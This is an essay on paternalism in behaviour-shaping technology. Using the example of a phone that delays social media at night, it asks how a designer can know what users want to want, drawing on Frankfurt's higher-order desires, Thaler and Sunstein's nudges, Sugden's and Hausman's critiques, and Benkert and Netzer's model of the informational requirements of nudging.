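# Paternalism in behaviour-shaping technology: how a machine's designer can know, or misjudge, what users want to want

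## What a steering machine has to know about its user

Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choices on the ground that it is good for them. Parents, doctors and governments have long practised it. Designers now practise it too, through apps that limit scrolling, feeds that put "worthwhile" posts first, thermostats that choose the setting and AI assistants that hold people to their goals. They usually defend the steering by saying that users want it. This is a claim about what users want on reflection, and the designer (the programmer, company or public body that decides how the machine steers) needs some way of knowing whether it is true.

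Suppose a phone delays social media after 10 p.m. Its owner taps the icon and waits a few minutes before the app opens. She scrolls every night, and she says she wishes she did not want to.

### Wanting, and wanting to want

The vocabulary for her situation comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished two levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire for some thing or action, such as her desire to keep scrolling. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as her desire not to want to scroll. Frankfurt also identified a narrower kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition, which according to Pomona College's course notes on his essay is wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. He illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it,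 but does not want to act on it by taking the drug.

When a phone user says of scrolling, "I wish I did not want to", she can mean that she would like the urge gone, or that she can put up with the urge as long as she doesn't act on it. A delay of a few minutes does little for the first wish, since she may well spend that time wanting to scroll, but it may do a good deal for the second.

*Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes Frankfurt's comparison of three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict does not want to act on his craving and struggles against it, but loses. The willing addict is glad of his craving, and if it faded he would do whatever it took to get it back. The "wanton" addict does not care which of his desires wins. All three take the drug, and the willing addict could not stop if he tried, yet Frankfurt holds that he takes it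 freely. The philosopher Scanlon remarks that only by coincidence does the willing addict want to act on the desire that moves him.

A person's inability to stop does not show that he wants help stopping. A wanton, who has never formed a view about his own scrolling, poses a different problem. He has no second-order desire for the machine to serve, so its designers cannot use the usual defence that they are helping him want what he wants to want.

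Most people who scroll at night are probably not addicts in Frankfurt's sense. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, an essay that applies Frankfurt to phones, cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74% had tried to cut down their phone time. The essay points out that wanting to cut down is not the same as being unable to, and that people also say they want to sleep more or drink less. For many of them, deleting the app is enough. A phone's owner may be a mild case of the unwilling addict, or she may want two good things, company and sleep, and regret whichever one she gave up that evening.

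### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

In *Libertarian Paternalism*, the best-known defence of steering people like her, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argued that institutions can steer people towards what is good for them while leaving every option open. They start with a cafeteria director who notices that the order of the food affects what customers take. The director has to put the food in some order, and can choose the one she thinks best for them, a random one, or one that will make them fat. Few people would recommend the last two. Phones involve the same kind of choice, because a designer also decides whether an app opens instantly at midnight.

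Thaler and Sunstein's main evidence concerns defaults, the options that take effect if the user does nothing. When one American employer began to enrol staff in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. They offer two explanations. Employees may take the default as a sign that somebody has thought about what suits most people, or they may put off the effort of changing it. If the 10 p.m. delay comes switched on with every new phone, many owners will keep it for one of these reasons, without having a strong view about scrolling.

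A default is one kind of nudge. Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008), quoted in the 2016 paper *Libertarian Paternalism*, defines a nudge as any feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or much changing people's economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". A short wait with a skip button fits this definition, but a lock until morning does not. A half-hour wait with no way round it is doubtful, because the option remains but takes longer to reach. The 2003 article describes a similar case, a cafeteria that moves the desserts to another room. On a standard economic analysis, this makes dessert-eaters worse off and helps nobody. But when self-control is taken into account, diners who would eat a dessert in front of them but could resist with a little help would prefer the arrangement.

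How is anyone to tell whether the diners, or the scrollers, are better off? In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted the answer "measured as objectively as possible", with an eye to the choices people would make if they knew all the facts, could think them through perfectly and never gave in to temptation. The book has the formula that stuck: nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Sugden, a critic of the approach, stresses that this makes the judge the person who receives the nudge, and not the planner who designs it. (Whether her judgement before the nudge counts, or after it, or only a well-informed one, is in dispute.)

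The formula does not clear anyone of paternalism and was never meant to. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) embraces the label and says that the standard is meant to discipline what paternalists do. One of his cases resembles that of the phone's owner. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad. Sunstein describes Ted as both a planner with second-order preferences and a doer with first-order ones, and says the pictures strengthen the planner. The nudge meets the standard because Ted welcomes the pictures both beforehand and afterwards.

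The standard "as judged by themselves" turns an ethical question into a question of knowledge. A paternalist of the older sort thinks drinking is bad whether or not the drinker enjoys it, and so needs to know only about drink. A designer of that sort could set the phone's delay from sleep research alone. A designer who accepts the standard has already agreed that the user's values should decide. The remaining questions are largely factual ones about what this woman wants on reflection and whether a delay will bring her closer to it. A designer who gets the answers wrong has failed by their own test, whatever their intentions.

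Sunstein compares successful paternalism to a satellite navigation device. It calculates a better route than the driver would have found, but the driver picks the destination, so the paternalism is one "of means, not ends". Helping the phone owner get the seven hours of sleep she wants would correct her means, while getting her off social media because the designer thinks evenings are for books would replace her ends. But a driver types in the destination, whereas the designer of the delay has to infer the phone owner's goal, perhaps from one rueful remark. The software would be the same whether it served her goal or the designer's.

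### Six things the designer must know

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) set aside most of the philosophical objections and argued that policymakers cannot get the knowledge that paternalistic policies need. The title borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners could not run an economy because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns particular times and places. Rizzo and Whitman say the same of knowledge about a person's temptations and how she handles them. They were writing about policies such as taxes and savings plans, but their six knowledge requirements also apply to phones.

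The designer must first identify the user's real aim. A user may prefer an early night when asked at noon but another half hour of videos at 11 p.m., and the inconsistency doesn't show which preference is the true one. Rizzo and Whitman illustrate this with money. A man chooses $100 in two years over $85 in one year. A year later, with nothing else changed, he takes $85 now over $100 next year. When both dates are in the future, he behaves as if a year's wait cuts a sum to 90% of its value, so the $100 counts as $90 and he prefers it to the $85. When the earlier date is today, he behaves as if the wait cuts it to 80%, so the $100 counts as $80 and he prefers the $85. He would be consistent if he used 90% throughout, 80% throughout, or some figure in between, so his inconsistency alone doesn't justify treating the patient rate as his true preference and the impatient one as a lapse, as several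 economists do.

An outsider may be worse than the person herself at judging what she wants. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by the economist Joel Waldfogel, in which people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from gifts, even though the givers were friends and relatives. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the goods were sweaters, books and the like, which involved no conflict between now and later of the kind that troubles the woman with the phone.

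A designer also has to know how large the user's error is. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin simulated the best tax on a tempting but unhealthy food. Half of their consumers have full self-control, and the other half multiply the value of everything that is not immediate by a factor β, where β = 1 would mean no bias towards the present. The best tax is 5.15% when β is 0.99 and 63.71% when β is 0.90. A government that assumed 0.90 when the true value was 0.99 would set the tax about twelve times too high and leave consumers worse off. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how strongly the best tax depends on β, and real estimates of people's impatience differ enormously from study to study. A designer likewise needs some idea of how far a user overshoots to choose sensibly between a delay of thirty seconds and one of thirty minutes.

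The user may also be correcting for the error already, for example by leaving her phone in the kitchen on weeknights. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who is paid in cash and drinks his wages away at a bar on the road home, so he starts taking another road. His detour is good evidence that he has a problem, but it is also his attempt to solve it. Anyone who designs a remedy for the original problem, ignoring the detour, will overcorrect. Some apparent lapses are even part of the solution. A person who allows herself dessert only on special occasions will look weak-willed to an observer who sees her only at birthdays. Likewise, two hours of scrolling on a Friday may be the user's reward for four nights without it.

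Errors can also interact. A smoker who cares too little about the future may still smoke too little by his own standards if he also overestimates the danger. The phone's owner might underestimate how tired she will be tomorrow and overestimate how much screens harm sleep. A designer who has measured only the first mistake may push her further from the evening she would choose if she made neither.

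What the machine has to know about its user changes over time, partly because of the steering itself. In an experiment that Rizzo and Whitman report, students could take a valuable test of their night-time mental abilities, either at 9 p.m. or at the less convenient hour of 1 a.m. Students who were offered no money braced themselves against the inconvenience by rating the test as more important. Those offered $20 did not, because outside pressure had taken the place of self-control. By analogy, a month of automatic delays in opening an app might end a user's habit of leaving her phone in the kitchen, and she would then be worse off than before if the delays were removed. Rizzo and Whitman concede that they know of no direct studies of this effect in policy, and paying students to sit a test is quite different from slowing down an app. It is safer to say that needs and temptations change with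 circumstances, so a setting that suits her in exam season may be wrong by July.

People also differ in all of these respects. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, 70% agreed and 22% disagreed. He reasonably takes this as a sign that many people would welcome help, but a delay on every phone would also affect the 22%. The people who most need help may not respond most, either. Moderate drinkers cut back more than heavy drinkers when prices rise, and a delay might likewise deter light scrollers while heavy ones wait through it. So knowing that the average user scrolls too much isn't enough to show that a delay helps on balance.

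Rizzo and Whitman conclude that steering can no longer be presumed to do good, not that it always does harm. They add that designers who lack the necessary knowledge will tend to substitute their own preferences. Sunstein has since argued that behavioural policy can, or plausibly could, overcome this problem. Rizzo and Whitman reject his argument in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*, and Hands (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, supports their arguments about knowledge.

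Phones change the argument somewhat, because software can set a different delay for each user and adjust it every week, whereas a tax is the same for everybody. This eases the difficulty about differences between people but not the one about aims, since more data on what a user does at noon and at 11 p.m. will not show which of the two preferences is hers. The six requirements also apply to getting the delay right. If she can dismiss it with one tap, though, the designer needs to know much less, because most mistakes will do little harm.

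### One delay, three users

Suppose a company adds the same delay before an app opens on three people's phones. One of them is a woman who wishes she did not want to scroll. She taps the icon at 10:40 p.m., and while she waits, she remembers that she meant to be asleep by eleven. She puts the phone down and is better off by her own judgement.

A man who works late shifts scrolls for an hour before bed. He enjoys it, has thought about it, and is glad he does it. He is like the willing addict, except that he isn't addicted. The delay takes up a few minutes of his night, which is a small loss, but the designer has also treated his settled preference as a weakness. The man is entitled to find that insulting, even if he can press a button to skip the wait.

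On the third phone, a woman is messaging a friend in crisis whom she can reach only through the social app. She leaves it to look up a helpline number, and when she comes back the wait starts again. She wants to answer him, and she wants that desire to be the one she acts on. The designer's mistake may do serious harm here, much of it to the friend rather than to the phone's owner.

The usage data for all three evenings begin with the same entry, a social app opened at 10:40 p.m. The woman with the friend and the woman who wishes she did not want to scroll may even be the same person on different nights.

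## Rival accounts of what a person really wants

The designer of the delay aims to serve what the phone's owner really wants. Philosophers and economists have proposed several accounts of what that is, and each would lead the designer to build a different phone.

### The desire about the desire

Frankfurt's distinction between having a desire and wanting to be moved by it gives designers the simplest rule. The designer should keep the phone's scrolling delay on if the owner wishes that the urge to scroll did not move her, and remove it for a man who scrolls happily after his late shift.

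It isn't obvious, though, why her wish should outrank her urge, since she has both at 10:40 p.m. Frankfurt (2005) points out that people can observe their own thoughts and feelings as if from a distance, and approve or disapprove of them. Her urge simply arises, whereas her wish is a response to observing it. That makes the wish more considered, but perhaps not more hers. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes the philosopher Stoecker's complaint of "glaring favouritism with respect to the higher parts of the soul".

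The philosopher Gary Watson made the best-known objection in 1975. If a desire to scroll counts as what a person really wants only when she also wants to have it, the second desire seems to need a third. The phone's owner might find her wish to scroll less a little priggish and want to be rid of it, then have doubts about that as well. Frankfurt had written that a person can end the series by committing herself "decisively" to one of her desires. Watson thought this arbitrary, because it amounts only to refusing to continue the series. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* describe a case in which somebody uses a microchip to implant a second-order desire in you. Acting on that desire would hardly make you free, and requiring a third-order desire wouldn't help, since a chip could implant that too.

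Frankfurt replied with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the sum, then check it again. Once the results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, she can stop without being arbitrary. Likewise, a person can stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict or doubt left to settle. Her decision is then wholehearted, and the desire she has decided on is fully her own. In 1992 Frankfurt went further and explained identifying with a desire in terms of "satisfaction", a state in which she has no inclination to change her condition.

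This probably stops the endless series, but only for people who have settled the matter, and a woman who deletes the app on Monday and reinstalls it on Thursday has not settled it. People can also be satisfied for poor reasons, as when someone feels no inclination to change because they have given up on ever sleeping well. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too passive, since Frankfurt himself describes persons as actively making up their minds.

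The philosopher David Velleman sees a danger in active identification, which he compares to repression. His example is Freud's patient the "Rat Man", who both loved and hated his father but would acknowledge only the love. Velleman thinks the effort to disown his hatred made him ill. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can side with one desire and stay aware of its rival. The phone's owner can admit that she loves the videos and still side with sleep, so the delay need not come with a message that the urge isn't really part of her.

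Second-order desires sometimes conflict with each other. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, imagines a man who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person", because he can no longer take sides among his ordinary desires. The phone's owner may want to be someone who is asleep by eleven and also someone her friends can always reach. Both desires are second-order, so the designer can't decide which to serve by picking the higher-order one.

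### Values and plans

Watson proposed dropping the orders of desire. On his account, people act freely when they act on what they value, meaning the ends they would name, in a calm and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. These are judgements about how to live rather than desires about desires, so the question of a third order does not arise in the same way, although one can still ask what gives the judgements their authority.

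A designer following Watson's model would have the phone ask its owner how she thinks her evenings are best spent, rather than whether she wishes she had different desires, and this could produce a better product. If she values her friendships and thinks the recommended videos are worthless, the phone should delay the videos and let messages through at once. A designer who knew only that she wished she scrolled less would probably have delayed both.

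Watson's original account doesn't handle fun well. He later conceded that people sometimes do a thing wholeheartedly without thinking it the best thing to do. A woman can watch silly videos for an hour, agree that a book would have been better for her, and regret nothing. On the original account, she has acted against what she really wants, and a phone designed to follow that account strictly would interrupt most of what people do to relax.

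Other philosophers look for something that lasts longer than a judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Michael Bratman adds that a person's actions must fit her longer-term plans. A plan such as "no videos in bed on weeknights" is easy to program, and it still allows videos on Fridays. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, connects plans to values. His example is Joe, who is committed to his health and is about to enter a cafeteria that sells cake. If Joe is "myopic", he plans to buy fruit but then buys the cake. If he is "sophisticated", he foresees this and drinks a litre of water beforehand to dull the craving. If he is "resolute", he sticks to his plan. DesRoches thinks resolute Joe does best, since he gets the fruit without the discomfort of the water.

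DesRoches draws no conclusions about nudges, but the delay is rather like the litre of water. The phone's owner loses a few minutes every time, and a person who could hold to her plan would be better off without the delay. For her, a line on the screen at ten o'clock with the plan in her own words would be enough. A designer who wants to serve her values should probably try that before the delay.

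### When the higher desire is the worse one

A woman with anorexia may want, with complete conviction, not to want food. On Frankfurt's account, her hunger is then not truly her own, and an app that helped her ignore it would serve what she really wants. Most people would say that her wish not to want food comes from the illness. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, neither the origin nor the content of a higher-order attitude matters on accounts of this type, so hers need not be rational, informed or acquired in a good way.

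Other accounts add a condition that would exclude her case. Some philosophers require that a person's motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons, and others that she can reconsider her attitudes through her own reasoning. "Relational" accounts require enough self-respect and self-trust to form her own point of view, which other people can prevent her from developing. All of these seem right about anorexia. But a designer who applied them would have to judge whether a user's mind is working properly before taking her word for what she wants. It is hard to see how a phone company could do that for millions of people, or why they should let it.

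Shame produces milder and much more common cases. Peeters describes a student who envies a rival's higher mark but chooses to act on his desire to congratulate the rival. Frankfurt would say that the student has made the kinder desire his own. Peeters suspects that the student wants to look decent to others and to himself, and that what Frankfurt takes for the real self may be a self-image kept up for show. A phone user may likewise say "I wish I didn't want to scroll" because it is a respectable thing to say. The designer could ask whether she would want the delay if nobody else knew she had it, but her answer will not reveal a social standard she has adopted as her own.

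In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that he ought to turn Jim in, and he sets off in a canoe to do it. When he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he can't go through with it, and lets them believe there is smallpox on the raft. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness. Frankfurt would consult Huck's wish about his own motives, and Watson his judgement of what is right, but both favour betraying Jim. A device that helped Huck stick to his principles would have helped him do something terrible.

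The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who discuss Huck's case, hold that an action belongs to a person when it comes from the most thoroughly integrated parts of their mind. Huck's friendship with Jim may well be more integrated into his mind than the rules he learned in town. If the phone's owner keeps opening the app to talk to a lonely brother, and scolds herself for lacking discipline, then on this view the phone should leave her alone.

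A defender of Frankfurt can reply that his theory concerns which desires are a person's own, and that a person's own desires can be bad. I think this is correct, but it doesn't help a designer, who offers "she wants to want it" as a reason to interfere. For that reason to hold, the higher desire must be a decent guide to what is good for her. It usually is when the alternative is another hour of videos. Huck's impulse was better than his principle because of what it did for Jim, and watching videos late at night rarely does anyone that much good.

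### The choices of a better-informed self

Economists have mostly asked instead, as Thaler and Sunstein did in 2003, what a person would choose if nothing clouded her judgement or weakened her will. They call the result her "latent", "true" or "purified" preferences. On this account, the phone should predict what its owner would do if she knew exactly how tomorrow morning would feel and had no trouble stopping. The prediction may contradict what she says. If twenty minutes of videos turned out not to reduce her sleep, she might still choose to watch them when fully informed, and the phone should then drop the delay she asked for.

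The approach works well for simple mistakes. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks the wine without knowing that it is poisoned. If she knew, her own preferences would lead her not to drink it. A user who wrongly believes that her phone's night mode protects her sleep is in the same position.

The idea that people would correct their own inconsistencies also has some merit. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* quotes a passage in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky suppose that people who found they were breaking the rules of rational choice would want to follow them. But it is much less clear what to correct when a person knows all the facts and still wants different things at different times.

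Joe's cake has become the standard test of this. Hausman had argued earlier that if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he truly prefers fruit. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden answered that Joe may also care about small pleasures, and may think life has room for spontaneity as well as resolve. How he weighs these depends on what he is attending to, so he chooses the cake when it is in front of him and regrets it when he looks in the mirror. Since nobody has shown that Joe reasons badly in the cafeteria, nobody has shown that his regret should override the choice he made there.

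Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden concluded that economists were picturing a human being as a perfectly rational agent "trapped inside" a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences that do not depend on how options are displayed, but the shell distorts them when the person chooses. The three found no psychological evidence for this agent. A phone owner may therefore have no firm underlying view about scrolling that would emerge without tiredness, distraction and weak will.

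Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, poses a dilemma about latent preferences. If they are states of mind, then people must be acting against their own better judgement whenever they choose inconsistently, which is implausible for, say, a subtle inconsistency between two gambles. If they are instead only what a person would want in better circumstances, we may learn nothing from them about what she wants now. For example, Thoma might no longer want to read and learn if she already had all the publicly available information, but that doesn't justify taking her books away.

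Her solution is to start with the person's present aims and correct only the reasoning that leads from them to choices. She defends a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which discards choices that are clearly mistakes and then looks for agreement among the rest. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Where the person's choices conflict, the method leaves the matter undecided. If a woman picks sleep at noon and videos at eleven, and neither choice is clearly a mistake, the method ranks neither option above the other. This will disappoint the designer, but it seems more honest than claiming that the woman is really herself at noon.

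### Sugden and Sunstein

Sugden also criticises how Thaler and Sunstein use the formula "better off, as judged by themselves", arguing that they move between two readings of it. One reading applies to people who admit to a self-control problem, such as the phone's owner, who means all along to stop at eleven but sometimes can't resist going on. Sugden agrees that a nudge can make someone like her better off by her own judgement, but he doubts that she is typical. Many late scrollers would say that all their friends are up at that hour, or that they will sort out their sleep next year, and neither is an admission of weak will.

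To justify nudging these scrollers too, Thaler and Sunstein need the other reading, on which the judge is a person's latent, error-free self. That reading covers nearly everyone, but these scrollers don't think they are making a mistake. The planner is the one claiming that their better selves would disagree, which Sugden calls straightforwardly paternalistic.

Sunstein, who accepts the label, replied that the formula works well in more cases than Sugden allows, because many people already have a clear goal and only need help reaching it. In his examples, Luke has heart disease, forgets his pills, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. Edna wants to join her university's pension plan, never gets round to it, and is pleased when the university enrols her. Sunstein also argues, citing his small online survey, that self-control cases are common. He adds that strong majorities in the United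 States, Britain, Germany and elsewhere approve of nudges towards healthy living.

Sunstein grants that some cases are harder. In one, Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He will have it if his doctor emphasises what he could lose by refusing, and refuse if the doctor emphasises what he could lose by having it. He will be equally content either way. Both outcomes satisfy the formula, so it can't settle which is better, and Sunstein accepts that somebody must then consider Thomas's welfare directly. He thinks the formula is still useful because it would rule out any nudge that left Thomas sorry.

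In his rejoinder, Sugden denied even this. Thomas is content because he still sees the operation the way his doctor described it. If he reads a website that stresses the risks just before surgery, he may wish he had refused, and the formula does not determine which of his two judgements counts. To choose between them, Sunstein must again rely on latent preferences, with all their problems.

Sugden's other objections are about evidence. People may vote for nudges because they think other people need them, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. Sunstein's survey covered any issue of self-control, large or small, in any part of life, and its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. Sugden would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that locked gamblers out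 of their accounts for a while. They used it about 3,000 times a week, or once a week for every 900 users.

Sugden has the stronger argument about Thomas, but neither he nor Sunstein has much evidence of how common self-control problems are. Sunstein's question was too easy to agree with, and panic-button use misses gamblers who haven't heard of the button or can't bring themselves to press it. Both men accept that a nudge can help someone like the phone's owner, who says she has trouble stopping. They disagree about the other people who would get the same delay by default.

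Sugden proposes that we give up trying to find out what people really want. In his view, people gain whenever they have more options. IREF's *Sugden's response to behavioural paternalism* quotes his description of a "responsible agent", who identifies with all her actions, past, present and future, and does not blame some of them on an alien self. This is nearly the opposite of Frankfurt's picture. A phone designed on Sugden's view would include the delay but leave it off until the user switched it on. The design is attractive, but it does not help someone like Edna, who wants the feature and never gets round to switching it on.

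### Preferences made on the spot

Sugden's doubts rest on a finding from psychology that people often have no stored preference for a researcher or designer to discover, and construct one when they have to choose. Hausman gives the example of Maryanne, a longtime vegetarian, who won't suddenly order steak. But her choice among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes in a Chinese restaurant might have been different if she had been in other company or the menu had used another font. The phone's owner may be just as firm about never scrolling at her mother's bedside, but have no fixed view about scrolling on an ordinary day.

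A designer who "purifies" a user's preferences may be inventing a ranking where none exists. Hausman describes a friend, Mary, who is close to being diabetic and took a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday night. On Wednesday morning she felt ill and wished she had more self-control, but she had known the risks and nobody had made her take it. She may think her true self is the one who would abstain. Hausman allows that she may equally be "a repressed epicure who has not yet shaken off an ascetic upbringing", and a policymaker has no way of telling which.

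Hausman still thinks the second helping was a mistake, because it was likely to harm her. He judges this by rules of thumb about what is good for most people, such as that fruit is healthier than mousse, that health is good, and that mousse has no other generally important benefit. These rules are too rough to justify forcing anyone, but he thinks they can justify putting the fruit in front, since people can easily reach past it for the mousse.

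For the phone, this means a short, skippable delay for everybody, because most people need more sleep than they get. The designer no longer has to guess anyone's hidden wishes, but the user is no longer the judge either, as Hausman openly says. Hausman also thinks Sunstein has already moved the same way without quite admitting it. Sunstein writes that the "lodestar" is people's own judgements, and in the next sentence that it is their welfare, for which their judgements are good but imperfect evidence. Hausman welcomes the second statement, while Sugden reads it as merely the reason for following people's own judgements. In the later *Behavioral welfare economics*, Sunstein criticises preference-based accounts for neglecting people's biases and the ingredients of a good human life, which puts him nearer to Hausman.

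Hausman's rules fit food better than phones. Mousse may have no important benefit that fruit lacks, but an app through which people reach their friends does have an important benefit that its alternatives lack. Hausman admits that his rules leave aside the hard questions about what well-being consists in, and he assumes that whoever does the nudging has the authority to promote uncontested benefits. He calls that assumption contestable even for governments, and a phone company has a weaker claim to such authority because nobody elected it.

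A nudge can also come before people have decided what they want. The philosopher Raskoff considers people whose preferences are incomplete, for example because they have not decided how much each of two careers matters to them. They exercise what she calls formative autonomy when they resolve this by deciding what kind of person to be. Nudging them towards one career, such as law, may make that decision for them. Similarly, a nineteen-year-old with her first phone may not have worked out how she wants to spend her nights, and a default bedtime could settle the question before she has thought about it.

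### The case for true preferences

Engelen and Ivanković, in *What I Really, Really Want*, think the economists have given up on true preferences too soon. They define true preferences as those that are more fundamental and stable than a person's passing impulses, and that express who she is or hopes to become. They accept Frankfurt's higher-order desires, DesRoches's values-based preferences and the philosopher Bernard Williams's work on authenticity as plausible accounts of such preferences, without choosing among them.

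Engelen and Ivanković respond to three objections to promoting people's true preferences. The first is that true preferences don't exist. They answer that without such preferences we could not make sense of autonomy, or of the ordinary experience of failing to live as we mean to. The second is that outsiders can't know what these preferences are. They see this as a difficulty to overcome, since researchers can identify situations in which people predictably form false beliefs or judge badly, and can use surveys and statistics to learn what most people want. The third is that governments have no business promoting true preferences even if they exist. They answer that people care a great deal whether they achieve what they set out to do, and that a nudge leaves dissenters free to choose otherwise.

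The first answer is convincing up to a point. People do have commitments, and the vegetarian's is a real one. But that doesn't show that a commitment lies behind every choice, and Engelen and Ivanković need one wherever they want to nudge. The designer of their phone would survey users about their evenings, add the delay for those who say they want to sleep but predictably stay up, and let everyone skip the delay. If the designer instead relied on statistics about what is good for most people, the phone would be almost indistinguishable from Hausman's, whatever the theory behind it.

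### Four metrics for one company

A product team has to turn whichever account it accepts into a number that software can raise or lower. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) treats this problem as comedy. In it, the executives of Gamaface, a fictional company that tells three billion users what to do next, meet to choose a metric for the good life.

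Randy, a libertarian, thinks behaviour shows what people value, so people who keep watching cat videos must value them. To allow for addiction, he would have the software interrupt users now and then to have them rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to be doing. Gamaface would then favour activities that users both do often and rate highly. This check might well identify Frankfurt's unwilling addict, if the question comes at the right moment. The phone's owner could give the videos an 8 at 10:50 p.m., while she is laughing, and a 3 at midnight.

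Harald, who studies users, would design the software to minimise regret. Users would look back over a timeline of their week and rate how closely each activity matched what their ideal self would do, and the software would steer them towards that ideal. This approach is close to Frankfurt's account of higher desires, and closer still to Watson's account of what a person values in a cool and honest moment. It would almost certainly keep the delay on. Randy finds it disrespectful to override what people want now for the sake of an ideal. Nichola, the company's ethicist, points out that regret is a poor guide, since a person might have regretted living differently even more.

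Nichola makes two proposals. In one, the software sets young users' defaults by what similar, older users valued and regretted. In effect, the older users stand in for the better-informed self, so nobody has to imagine one. But a woman of sixty may be a different person from a woman of twenty, not a better-informed version of her. In the other proposal, which relies on experts, Gamaface would reduce conditions that make almost everyone miserable, such as loneliness, and beyond that let each user choose a philosopher or religion to follow. The part about misery works much like Hausman's rules of thumb, while the choice of a guide allows for Watson's values, provided that users pick one they already believe in.

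Lyngs and colleagues find no decisive argument for any of these metrics, though they think all of them better than counting clicks or minutes. They also cite research in which people's support for a nudge depended mainly on whether they shared the idea of the good life behind it. They suggest letting users choose how the system should infer their preferences, which is sensible and would spare the designer from having to decide between Frankfurt and Hausman. But the same user might well choose Harald's metric if asked at noon and Randy's if asked at eleven at night.

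## What observed choices can and cannot tell a designer

The easiest evidence to collect about a user's real wants, however a designer defines them, is what the user does. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, a method called revealed preference. By this method, a customer who takes an apple when she could have had an orange prefers apples. The method fails for nudges, which change what people choose without changing what they want. Anyone a nudge works on must be choosing against her own preference either with the nudge or without it, and her choices don't show which.

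### Working back from behaviour

Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, asked when a planner can get round this difficulty. (The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in 2018.) In their model, each person ranks the options by how good they are for her, and nobody else can see this ranking, which they call her welfare preference. She meets the options in some frame, f, such as an order or a default, which affects what she picks but not how good anything is for her. A distortion function, d, then gives her behaviour:

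d(welfare preference, f) = the preference she appears to have

The planner sees the frame and how a person behaves under it. Benkert and Netzer also assume that the planner knows exactly how the person makes decisions, which is generous. The planner can then list every ranking of the options that would have produced that behaviour. One frame counts as better than another only if it leads to choices at least as good under every ranking on the list.

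Their two main examples are easy to adapt to a phone. Suppose its evening screen offers a chat with friends, an audiobook, a brain-teaser and a documentary, and the owner prefers them in that order. Some are unavailable on some evenings, because her friends are offline or she has finished the book, so over time the designer sees her choose from many different combinations.

In one example the owner is a "satisficer", who takes the first option that is good enough. Only her two favourites, the audiobook and the chat, are good enough. The screen lists options alphabetically, so she reaches the audiobook first and picks it whenever there is one, even on nights when her friends are online and she would have enjoyed the chat more. Without an audiobook she picks the chat. If neither is available, she looks again at what is left and takes the brain-teaser over the documentary. She behaves exactly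 like someone who likes audiobooks best and chatting second.

Suppose a user's two favourite options are an audiobook and a chat, and she picks whichever is listed first. A designer who knows how she decides can work out that these are her top two, but not which she prefers. The screen should list her favourite first, because otherwise she will miss it whenever both are available. More data will not help. If the designer moves the chat to the top, the user will pick it whether or not she prefers it to the audiobook.

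In the other example she searches only as far as she has to. The phone shows two options on a first screen and two on a second, which she opens only if nothing on the first is available. Among the options on any one screen she chooses perfectly. The designer tries two arrangements:

| First screen | She appears to rank | The designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook, brain-teaser | Audiobook, brain-teaser, chat, documentary | She prefers the audiobook to the brain-teaser, and the chat to the documentary |
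| Audiobook, documentary | Audiobook, documentary, chat, brain-teaser | She prefers the audiobook to the documentary, and the chat to the brain-teaser |

After seeing what the user chooses under one arrangement, the designer is left with six possible rankings, and each of the four activities is in the top two of at least one. After both arrangements, four rankings are left, and they all put the audiobook and the chat in the top two, so the first screen should show that pair. The designer still doesn't know that the user prefers the chat to the audiobook, but this no longer matters, because the user will choose correctly when she sees both.

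Satisficers and limited searchers look much alike from outside, since both mostly pick what the phone shows them first. But the designer can find the best screen for limited searchers and never for satisficers. *Nudging Does Not Necessarily Improve Decisions*, a University of Zurich news article about the research, quotes Netzer as saying that nobody can tell whether a nudge improves people's choices "until we understand how they reach their decisions". The article imagines a canteen that wants its staff to eat salad. Some diners are limited searchers, who consider only the first three of five dishes on the menu and pick the best of the three. If salad really is the best meal for them, moving it into the first three helps. Others are satisficers, who order the first dish that will do, and nobody can say whether the salad has displaced a steak they would have enjoyed more.

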